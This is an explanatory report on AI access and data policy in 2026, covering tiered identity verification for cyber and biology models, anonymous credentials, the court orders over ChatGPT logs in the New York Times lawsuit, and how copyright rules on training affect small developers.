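Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models block most cyber work. The lowest tier of the verification programme unblocks tasks such as malware analysis, and the middle tier adds authorised attacks to test a system's defences. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the highest tier, for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic and the US government vet each of these organisations together.

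Proving identity is not enough to get the most capable tools. OpenAI does not let individuals apply for Daybreak Red, and without Red its GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards, so an independent researcher who has passed every check gets the same version of OpenAI's best models as everyone else. OpenAI also offers GPT-Rosalind, a specialised biology model. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, reported that eligible organisations worldwide could apply from June, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the plan for academic laboratories covers only US universities.

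For the riskiest capabilities, Anthropic and OpenAI usually want both to know who the customer is and to monitor what the customer does. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires members' conversations to be available for monitoring, except for organisations that already have an exemption. OpenAI does not grant zero data retention with Daybreak. Zero-retention customers who want GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted cyber model, must first set up Private Safety Processing.

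### What the checks cost

Paying customers have usually already given the provider a name and a card number. People lose more anonymity if they use free accounts or deliberately hide their identity, as a dissident or a worker preparing to report an employer might. Once they verify an account, the provider can connect their legal name to the conversations it stores. When Anthropic introduced its identity check in April 2026, TechRadar reported that some users feared the company would keep their data and use it for other purposes.

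Someone could also steal the documents, and people can't change their face or date of birth the way they can change a stolen password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers who broke into a contractor's system might have taken photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the users had sent in to contest decisions about their age. AI companies can avoid storing documents themselves by using a specialist such as Persona, but a company that verifies people for many clients is a more valuable target.

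Some people cannot pass an identity check because they have no official proof of identity, a group the World Bank has estimated at about 850 million. Nationality and residence can also limit access. OpenAI accepts documents only from supported countries, and Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users*, reported that the company was also restricting higher-risk organisations and jurisdictions. Anthropic considers whether an applicant's government could compel it to share access. This is a reasonable concern about a state-controlled laboratory, but it also counts against a hospital in the same country.

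Mistakes are hard to correct. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported that Anthropic accepted them at once but OpenAI rejected them, although Persona had confirmed their identity. Support staff said they could not escalate the case. This is one complaint, and OpenAI may have had another reason for the refusal, but OpenAI states in its instructions that staff cannot override a result. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, but it is unclear whether losing access to an AI model is significant enough to qualify.

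Small providers can pay a verification company to check passports. But judging whether a laboratory's research is legitimate takes expert staff, and few small companies could arrange for the US government to help vet their customers.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

A provider often needs to know only one fact about a user, but a passport reveals many. Anthropic checks that users are adults through Yoti, a verification company that examines a selfie or document, deletes it, and tells Anthropic only whether the person passed. Users still have to trust Yoti to delete the selfie or document.

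Cryptography can remove the need for that trust. Suppose a university wants its laboratory staff to be able to prove their affiliation to an AI provider anonymously:

1. The university confirms that a person works in one of its laboratories, which it knows as their employer.
2. The person's phone creates a random serial number, disguises it mathematically and sends the disguised version to the university.
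3. The university signs it with a secret key that it uses only for laboratory staff. The phone then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
4. The person shows the number and signature to the AI provider, which checks them against the university's public key.

The provider learns that the university vouched for this person, but not who the person is. The university cannot help identify them, because it never saw the serial number.

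In one common version, the university's public key consists of two numbers, N and e, and its secret key is a number d. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by N. The phone converts the serial number into a fixed-length fingerprint, m, picks a random number r, and sends the university m × r^e. The university raises this to the power d. The keys are built so that raising a number to the power e and then d gives back the original number, so the university returns m^d × r. The phone divides by r to get the signature, m^d. The provider raises the signature to the power e and checks that the result is m. Some value of r would connect any disguised number to any fingerprint, so the university and the provider could not match them by comparing records.

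Apple's devices already use signatures of this type to show websites that a request comes from a genuine device without identifying its owner. By the end of 2026, EU law requires member states to offer a digital identity wallet that lets people disclose selected facts about themselves. But when Anthropic and OpenAI verify someone's identity, they require a physical document and do not accept digital IDs.

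Anonymity also protects people whom the provider has banned. Someone who loses an account for seeking help with a pathogen can get a fresh signature and open another, and the provider cannot tell it is the same person. Engineers can partly solve this by having the phone derive a pseudonym from a secret in the credential and the provider's name. The person then keeps the same pseudonym with that provider, which can ban it without learning a name. But the provider can link everything the person does under that pseudonym. It also cannot warn a rival, because the person has a different pseudonym there, and it will not recognise someone who obtains a second credential from another institution.

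An anonymous credential does not show its holder's intentions, and a dishonest scientist can have a genuine affiliation. The holder can also lend it to someone else. Investigators could not use it to trace the user after an attack, whereas the American cloud proposal aimed partly to make records of users' identities available to the police. Trusted-access programmes also need someone to hold responsible. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the customer to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and to cover certain legal costs, which a provider could not enforce against an anonymous user. Anonymous credentials therefore suit simple checks, such as age or affiliation, better than access to the most dangerous capabilities.

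### Do identity checks deter serious misusers?

There is little direct evidence of how well identity checks prevent misuse. Neither company's description of its programmes gives the number of applicants it refused or of approved users it later caught misusing its models. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, an application form in Japanese, says the checks will not prevent all misuse but predicts that they will greatly reduce the risk when combined with other safeguards. When OpenAI began verifying organisations in 2025, the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the method checked organisations, not their individual users.

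The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms carry out such checks by emailing thousands of businesses that set up companies for clients, in more than 180 countries. They posed as consultants who wanted a company that could not be traced to them. International standards required the firms to identify their clients, but nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all. The study measured whether firms complied, not whether the checks deterred anyone, and a handful of frontier AI companies are easier to supervise than thousands of small firms. Still, people who want to avoid identification could use whichever AI provider checks least carefully.

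An identity check is most likely to stop people who act on impulse or fear being named. It also makes a ban harder to evade, because a banned user needs someone else's document to return. But a state-backed hacking group can obtain stolen identities or take over a verified account, and an account is more worth stealing if it gives access to a model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by tightening logins. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that from 1 September 2026 individual members had to log in with a passkey tied to a physical device or return to standard access. Anthropic has given members of its lowest tier until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant logins.

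There is better evidence that trusted access helps defenders. According to Claims Journal, organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for securing critical software, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The figure comes from a survey of partners and does not show how many they would have found with ordinary models. But ordinary models block much of this work, and a provider that could not tell defenders from strangers would have to refuse both or help both. This is a good reason to ask for identification from people who want a model to attack a system, even if they have permission to attack it, but not from people who want help with ordinary tasks.

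## Can copyright owners demand chat logs that users want deleted?

A company facing a lawsuit has to keep anything that might be evidence, and for a chatbot company this can include its users' private conversations. The leading example is the lawsuit The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan federal court in December 2023. Several other publishers joined, including the Daily News, Ziff Davis, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting. They claim that OpenAI trained its models on millions of their articles without permission, and that ChatGPT reproduces parts of them. OpenAI's logs of what ChatGPT wrote are the most direct evidence of whether it reproduces the articles.

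In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang supervises discovery in this case, and District Judge Sidney Stein hears objections to her decisions.

### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025 Wang refused the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve all its logs, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users deleted. OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so when the publishers repeated their request in May. Wang's *Order* of 13 May 2025 directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI (2025) protested the next day that complying would force it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people.

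OpenAI also argued that the deleted chats would add nothing to the tens of billions it had kept. In the *Order* of 16 May 2025, Wang responded with a hypothetical user who gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If such users delete their chats more often than others, the remaining chats understate the copying. Stein upheld the order on 26 June, saying it was a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they are infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

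The inference is reasonable but weak, because people also delete chats about their health, money or marriage. A draft order in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* (2025) would have tested it by comparing samples, and lifted the duty if the publishers found no material difference. OpenAI later sampled its logs, but the result is redacted in the public version of the publishers' account.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and businesses using OpenAI's programming interface without zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or zero-retention customers. As with retention for safety, individuals and small firms had less protection than large organisations. OpenAI had told users that it would permanently remove deleted chats within 30 days unless it had to keep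 them for legal reasons.

Some users tried to join the case to object, but the court turned them away because they were not parties to it, as *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users' deleted chats* reported. Judge Wang tried to reassure users at a hearing on 27 May, saying that the order was "not forever" and that nobody would make the data public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

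The parties agreed to end the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which Wang approved on 9 October, allowed OpenAI to resume deleting chats as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to almost 90 website domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the stored chats, and that it would not give them to the Times "at this time".

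### The order to hand over 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read chats that users had not deleted. OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion. They later asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. The publishers accepted this as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats.

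Wang rejected this in her *Order* of 7 November 2025, which required OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. She found that this step and the existing protective order, which restricts who may see the material and how they may use it, adequately protected users. She also noted that another court had ordered Anthropic to hand over five million records in a case brought by music publishers.

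OpenAI (2025) filed an objection with Stein, writing that the publishers themselves had admitted that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations were unrelated to their claims. It still had to produce the sample in December, while the objection was pending. In another filing, OpenAI (2025) objected to giving the same logs to a group of authors suing it.

On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld Wang's orders, ruling that she had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the relevance of the logs (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). Stein added that Wang had not needed to explain why she rejected the proposal to search the sample, according to Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

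In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI for destroying and hiding evidence. They allege that it kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and had to replace more than a million conversations already chosen for the sample. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample.

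The court does not seem to have ruled on the sanctions request. Both sides have also asked Stein to decide parts of the case without a trial. The publishers were still waiting for that decision on 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### The publishers' need and the users' expectations

The publishers cannot get this evidence anywhere else. They can prompt ChatGPT themselves, but OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times manipulated prompts to force the model to repeat articles, and that people do not use ChatGPT this way. If artificial prompts prove little, the natural way to test whether ChatGPT repeats articles in ordinary use is to examine real conversations.

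OpenAI has since relied on the logs to argue that training on the articles was fair use. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), it reported that its expert had found only 24 conversations in the 20 million with verbatim copying, none of it longer than 43 words. The logs have therefore helped both OpenAI, which fought to withhold them, and its opponents, who needed them to check its claims.

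Users had copied nothing in all but a tiny fraction of the conversations, and only OpenAI spoke for them, although it had its own reasons for keeping evidence from the publishers. A Times spokesperson told Fox News that "No ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk", because OpenAI had anonymised the chats and a protective order covered them (*OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*). Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, put some of the blame on OpenAI, telling Bloomberg Law that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data (*OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*). This is fair criticism of OpenAI over the stored chats, but not over the deleted ones, which it was trying to erase.

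In January 2025, OpenAI told the court that it had no way to preserve only the conversations that referred to the publishers' work. The publishers now allege that it already had tools to find those conversations, and a set of 78 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI replies that the 78 million come from the same data as the sample. If the publishers are right about the tools, OpenAI could have kept the relevant chats and deleted everyone else's, so it was partly responsible for the order that it called an invasion of privacy.

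### Would a smaller sample have been enough?

Measuring something rare takes a large sample. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 reproduced protected text. A sample of 20 million would contain about 200 such conversations. A sample of 100,000 would contain one on average, with a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

An expert who finds no reproductions in a random sample of n logs can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance that the sample contains none is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. For a sample of 100,000 logs, the limit is three in 100,000. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, and at that rate every ten billion would contain 300,000 reproductions.

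The rate that OpenAI's expert reported was much lower than one in 100,000. Finding 24 cases in 20 million is about one in 830,000.

| Logs examined | Expected cases at 1 in 100,000 | Upper limit on the rate if none are found | Expected cases at OpenAI's reported rate | Chance of finding none at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 33,000 | 0.12 | 89% |
| 1 million | 10 | 1 in 330,000 | 1.2 | 30% |
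| 5 million | 50 | 1 in 1.7 million | 6 | Under 1% |
| 20 million | 200 | 1 in 6.7 million | 24 | Almost nil |

A sample of 100,000 would therefore have been too small to be useful. A sample of five million, the size in the Anthropic case, would probably have shown that verbatim copying was rare, at roughly one in a million. The other 15 million mainly narrowed the margin of error. With 24 cases, the 95 per cent range for the true rate is about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. With the six cases expected in a sample of five million, it would have been about 0.4 to 2.6 per million.

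Small publishers had more to gain from the full sample because they might have found nothing in a quarter of it. Ziff Davis's expert found a rate equivalent to about four conversations in 20 million, and the rates for the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept were equivalent to no more than two each.

These figures are for the logs that software must search, and lawyers may need to read far fewer. OpenAI could have searched all 20 million on its own machines and given the publishers the matches, plus a random selection of the rest to check for missed cases. If the publishers read 300,000 of the rest and found no cases, the software would have missed fewer than one in 100,000 logs. But that could still mean 200 missed cases, eight times as many as OpenAI's expert found. Showing that the software missed fewer than one in a million would take a selection of three million logs.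 Even then, OpenAI would have withheld about 85 per cent of the 20 million.

The sample of 20 million chats left out deleted and temporary ones, as the law firm Anderson Kill noted, and a larger sample would not correct for that. If users had deleted a tenth of all conversations, and those reproduced articles ten times as often as the rest, the true overall rate would be 1.9 times the rate in the surviving logs. A random million of the deleted chats would reveal the difference, with about 12 cases compared with about one in a million surviving chats. Wang could have tested her paywall hypothetical by having OpenAI keep a random fraction of deleted chats, although nobody knew in May 2025 how large that fraction needed to be.

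### What a chat reveals without a name

OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the de-identification as removing personal details and other sensitive information, such as passwords. OpenAI said that only the Times's outside lawyers and their consultants could see the de-identified chats. It also set access controls to stop them from copying or printing irrelevant chats.

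Software can recognise an email address or a telephone number in a chat log, but it is harder to recognise ordinary details that together identify someone. A teacher might ask for help with a letter about a colleague's arrest and mention the subject she teaches, the size of the town and her own illness. Anyone who knows the town could identify her, even with every name removed. The log would also contain information about her colleague, who never used ChatGPT.

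People have been identified from search logs that had their names removed. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each user's name. Reporters at The New York Times traced the searches of user 4417749 to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. AOL's release was riskier than disclosing a sample of chats in a lawsuit, because anyone could read it and it grouped each person's searches together. A protective order limits access to a few people whom a court can punish. But it does not stop thieves, and if just one conversation in 1,000 still identified someone, the sample would contain 20,000 such conversations.

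Removing more text protects users better but also removes evidence. OpenAI delivered its first version in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly 1,000 per conversation, and Wang called it unusable. The publishers complained that OpenAI had removed the addresses of their web pages, according to MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*. A link to an article can help identify a reader, but it can also show which article ChatGPT was copying. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026.

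### If the company were European

If a European company received an order like Wang's, the GDPR would treat keeping the chats and sending them abroad as separate acts. If the order came from a court in its own country, the company could rely on a legal obligation as its ground for keeping them. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023) that a national court must weigh the interests of the people in the records and respect data minimisation before ordering disclosure.

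An order from an American court does not count as a legal obligation under Article 6 of the GDPR, which recognises only duties in EU or member state law. A company under such an order would have to rely on its legitimate interest in defending the lawsuit. The right to erasure has an exception for legal claims, but it covers only data that is necessary for those claims. This could justify keeping a random sample, or the chats that match a publisher's articles, but it would be hard to justify keeping every deleted chat indefinitely.

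Sending the chats to the United States would be harder still. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement. One such agreement is the Hague Evidence Convention, which lets an American court ask the authorities in the company's country for evidence. Article 49 also permits transfers that are necessary for legal claims, but European regulators interpret it narrowly and expect companies to consider first whether anonymised data would be enough.

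American courts do not have to wait for this process. The US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that, after weighing the interests on both sides, they may order a foreign company to produce evidence even if its home country's law forbids it. The company could then face American sanctions if it withholds the logs, or a European fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it hands them over. Its safest course would be to search the logs in Europe, send only the matches, and ask the American court to accept this.

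OpenAI faced a version of this problem in 2025, because the GDPR also protects its European users. When asked whether the May order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said only that it was complying because it had to follow the law, and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards. Under the October agreement, OpenAI no longer had to preserve most European chats, but no court had ruled that the GDPR required this. It still had to preserve chats from accounts linked to the named domains, including those in Europe.

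## Does copyright leave model training to the richest companies?

The publishers suing OpenAI also want the court to rule that a developer needs permission to train a model on their articles. If courts adopt that rule, every developer will have to license roughly the same library, however few customers it has. A $100 million library would cost $1 per customer for a company with 100 million customers, and $10,000 per customer for a company with 10,000.

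Small developers can't easily train on copyrighted works without a licence and fight the claim later. A US court can normally award $750 to $30,000 for each registered work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A developer that trained on 100,000 registered books and lost in court would normally owe at least $75 million.

Companies with their own archives or platforms need fewer licences. About half the text that Bloomberg used to train a financial model in 2023 came from its own files. Adobe trained its image generator largely on its stock photo library. Google has scanned tens of millions of books and owns YouTube. Meta and X hold their users' posts, although privacy law affects how the companies may use them.

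The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, told a San Francisco court in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) that a licensing requirement would leave the technology to "the very few companies that can afford to make those deals". They also cited the law professor Matthew Sag, who says that licensing "does not scale" because too few owners control enough text to make negotiation practical. Many of Chamber of Progress' partners build generative AI and would gain from free training, but a developer would still have to find and pay a very large number of website owners, some of whom are untraceable.

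### What the law requires in late 2026

In June 2025, two judges in the same San Francisco court ruled on training AI with books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria found that Meta's use of 13 authors' books was highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the originals. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, but had no evidence of it.

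Chhabria thought authors with better evidence would often win, because a model can flood the market with competing books. Alsup rejected that theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write creates too many competitors. The 13 authors have since asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Circuit Judge Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) had the opposite outcome. Three University of Toronto students founded Ross to build an AI search engine for lawyers. Ross's contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos using thousands of headnotes (short summaries of the points of law in a judgment) from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. On 29 September 2026 the appeals court agreed with the trial judge that copying 2,243 of the headnotes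 was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used them for a very similar purpose.

Ross had asked for a licence, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Meanwhile, Thomson Reuters trained its own AI search tool on its headnotes. Ross closed in 2021, saying the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. So a licence requirement can shut a rival out completely, not just raise its costs. In Thomson Reuters' favour, the judgments themselves were free to use, and Ross could have paid lawyers to write original questions about them.

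The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. If headnotes that closely follow a court's language are protected, competitors have fewer ways to state the law. Kevin Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, welcomed the ruling on behalf of rights holders. But the court stressed that Ross's tool was not generative, and lawyers expect other courts to test the court's reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling threatens a service that summarises the news for former newspaper readers more than a general chatbot trained on novels.

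More decisions are due. The same court in San Francisco will hear a fair use dispute between authors and the software company Databricks on 18 December, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). In music publishers' suit against Anthropic over song lyrics, the judge seemed open to the fair use defence in one October hearing but called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" in a later one, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

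EU law is more favourable to small developers, because they can rely on the text and data mining exception wherever owners have not opted out. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the EU's Court of Justice, said that this exception generally covers the training of language models (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026)). The court does not have to follow him. He also treated the training questions as hypothetical and warned that some of his views on such questions were provisional (Szpunar (2026), *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*). In November 2025 a Munich court held that the exception did not protect OpenAI after its models memorised song lyrics.

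Szpunar focused on chatbots that fetch news articles to answer a question. He would let a chatbot report the facts in an article, but he thinks a provider may infringe the publisher's rights if the chatbot gets past a paywall, or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. His approach would let a start-up answer questions about the news without signing a deal with any publisher, if it could build effective filters.

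The opt-out still creates a market in which small developers have to pay. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues studied the websites behind C4, a public dataset that many developers have used. Within about a year, website owners had fully closed off more than 5 per cent of the text in C4, and more than 28 per cent of the text from the most actively maintained and important sites. Developers who had already collected those pages had a head start over those who began later.

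British law is stricter. The Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) lists an exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. The government had favoured an opt-out system like the EU's, but dropped this preference on 18 March 2026. By October it had not said what regulatory action it would take, according to the House of Commons committee letter *AI and copyright* (2026).

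A commercial developer therefore needs permission to train a model in Britain, but may not need permission to sell one there that was trained abroad. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, and lost its main copyright claim in the High Court in 2025. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, but the appeal will not settle every British question about AI and copyright (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). If the High Court's ruling stands, the British rule will mainly burden developers who want to train in Britain.

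### What the Bartz settlement bought

In *Bartz*, Anthropic won the argument about training but still agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Judge Alsup had considered the training separately from how Anthropic obtained some of the books. The company had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites and kept them in a permanent library. He did not consider building this library fair use, according to a case summary by the law firm BakerHostetler.

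A second judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books on 20 July 2026. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of them (Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026)). The judge rejected objections that the sum was too small (Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026)). The authors' lawyers are to receive roughly $101.5 million (Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*), or about $210 per book.

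The $3,000 covers past piracy. It does not license Anthropic to train future models on the books, and Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files. Alsup ruled that Anthropic could buy printed books, cut off the bindings, scan the pages and train on the scans without the authors' permission. The second column below shows what a collection would cost if every developer paid the settlement price as a licence fee. The third shows the cost of buying and scanning used copies instead, assuming $20 per copy.

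| Books in the collection | At $3,000 per book | At $20 per book |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3 million | $20,000 |
| 10,000 | $30 million | $200,000 |
| 100,000 | $300 million | $2 million |
| 482,000 | $1.45 billion | $9.6 million |

A start-up that spent all of the $20 million it had raised could buy fewer than 7,000 books at the settlement price. At $20 each, it could buy 100,000 books with a tenth of that money.

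A university project with a $1 million grant could pay for 333 books at the settlement price. The university's library may already own hundreds of thousands of books, and the project could use Alsup's reasoning to argue that it is allowed to scan them.

Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, the month it agreed to settle, so the settlement came to less than an eighth of one funding round. A leading lab can therefore survive a payment of this size, but a start-up that had downloaded the same files could not.

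But nobody could pay $3,000 for every book's worth of text in a large training set. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. If a book has about 130,000 tokens, the 482,000 books in the settlement would make up less than 0.5 per cent of that. Buying all 15 trillion at the same rate would cost about $350 billion.

Courts have not settled whether using pirated copies makes training unlawful. Alsup doubted that such training could ever be fair use, but he did not decide the case on that basis, as EFF and Chamber of Progress emphasise. Chhabria thought fair use could also cover a download made for a transformative purpose. In the Databricks case, the plaintiffs want the court to reject the fair use defence unless the developer lawfully acquired every copy in its training data.

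Such a rule would most burden people who use datasets that others have assembled. EFF and Chamber of Progress cite Stefan Baack's finding that at least 64 per cent of the language models published between 2019 and 2023 used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. An archive of that size inevitably contains infringing copies, and a small team cannot check billions of pages. A narrower rule that punished only developers who knowingly take a pirated collection would protect authors against the conduct in *Bartz* and leave small developers free to use ordinary web archives.

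### Who signs licensing deals

Most of the large licensing deals reported by newspapers involve very big buyers. The Wall Street Journal reported the prices of the News Corp and New York Times agreements, and Reuters reported the price of Reddit's. The Authors Guild described the terms that HarperCollins offered its authors, and Bloomberg named Microsoft as the buyer in that deal.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported terms |
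|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI (2024) | More than $250 million over five years |
| Reddit | Google (2024) | About $60 million a year |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft (2024) | $5,000 per book for three years, shared equally between author and publisher |
| The New York Times | Amazon (2025) | $20 million to $25 million a year |

These prices are small for the buyers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. The News Corp deal averages about $50 million a year, less than 1 per cent of that. Smaller AI companies sometimes offer publishers a share of their income instead. Perplexity, an AI search company, said in 2025 that it would give publishers 80 per cent of the revenue from one of its subscription plans.

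Many of these agreements are not exclusive, and Reddit sold access to both Google and OpenAI. But in July 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that Google was the only major search engine showing recent Reddit posts, because Reddit was blocking the others. Reddit said the others had not made enforceable promises about how they would use its content for AI. A seller that offers its content to everyone can therefore still exclude companies that cannot or will not accept its terms.

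Licensing deals between large companies may also determine whether small ones have to pay, because one of the four fair use factors is the effect on the market for the work. The rights holders' group Copyright Alliance (2026) has told the court in the OpenAI litigation that "robust licensing markets for AI training" exist and that unlicensed developers therefore deprive owners of income. EFF and Chamber of Progress reject a related argument, that researchers should buy licences. They call it circular because owners lose a fee only if the law entitles them to one.

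Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost licence fees for AI training as market harm. If a higher court counted them, each licence that OpenAI or Google signed would become evidence that a start-up needed one too. A rich company that bought licences to avoid lawsuits would then raise its rivals' costs, whether or not it meant to.

### Google's crawler

Google can get text that other AI companies have to buy or do without, because websites depend on its search engine for visitors. A publisher can block OpenAI's training crawler (a program that visits web pages and copies them) and lose little, but if it blocks Google's main crawler, it disappears from Google Search.

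Since 2023 Google has let publishers opt their pages out of training for its Gemini models, but the opt-out does not cover AI features inside Google Search. At a hearing in the US government's antitrust case in May 2025, Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified that the search division could still train on pages whose owners had opted out. Google had removed half of one 160-billion-token collection because of publishers' opt-outs.

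Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, has tried to measure the advantage. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in late 2025 that Google saw 3.2 web pages for every page that OpenAI saw. Cloudflare sells tools for charging AI crawlers, so it has an interest in the dispute.

In March 2024 the French competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking promises about how it would deal with news publishers. One of the breaches was training its chatbot, then called Bard, on their content without telling them. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was using publishers' articles for AI without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. The Commission is also examining YouTube, where Google can train on creators' videos but its terms prevent rivals from doing so.

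In January 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search summaries while staying in ordinary search results. US publishers had hoped for a similar opt-out from the antitrust case against Google, but Judge Amit Mehta did not include one in the remedies he ordered in September 2025.

Thibault Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, argues that Szpunar's approach assumes publishers can bargain with Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. A right to refuse has little value if a publisher loses most of its readers by using it. Requiring Google to separate its search crawler from its AI crawler would end its free supply of pages and let publishers license them to several developers. This would help publishers and rival developers, so it would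 serve both copyright and competition aims.

### What free training would leave unchanged

Training a frontier model would still be expensive if the data were free, because it takes enormous amounts of computing power. If OpenAI never had to pay a publisher, it would still lead in chips, engineers and customers. Free data would help developers below the frontier more. A non-profit with $20 million for computing might just manage to train a useful model, and paying another $20 million for a library of training data would double its costs. But most small AI companies build on other companies' models instead of training large ones from scratch, so they pay licence fees only as part of the price of those models.

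Free training also means that authors lose income to the companies whose models compete with them. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers to imitate well-known authors, then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works to do the same. Both experts and ordinary readers preferred the model's passages. The median cost of producing the imitations was $81 per author. The passages were short, so the study does not show that people would buy a whole novel written this way. But it is the kind of evidence that Chhabria found missing from *Kadrey*, and it shows that even a small company could afford to harm authors this way.

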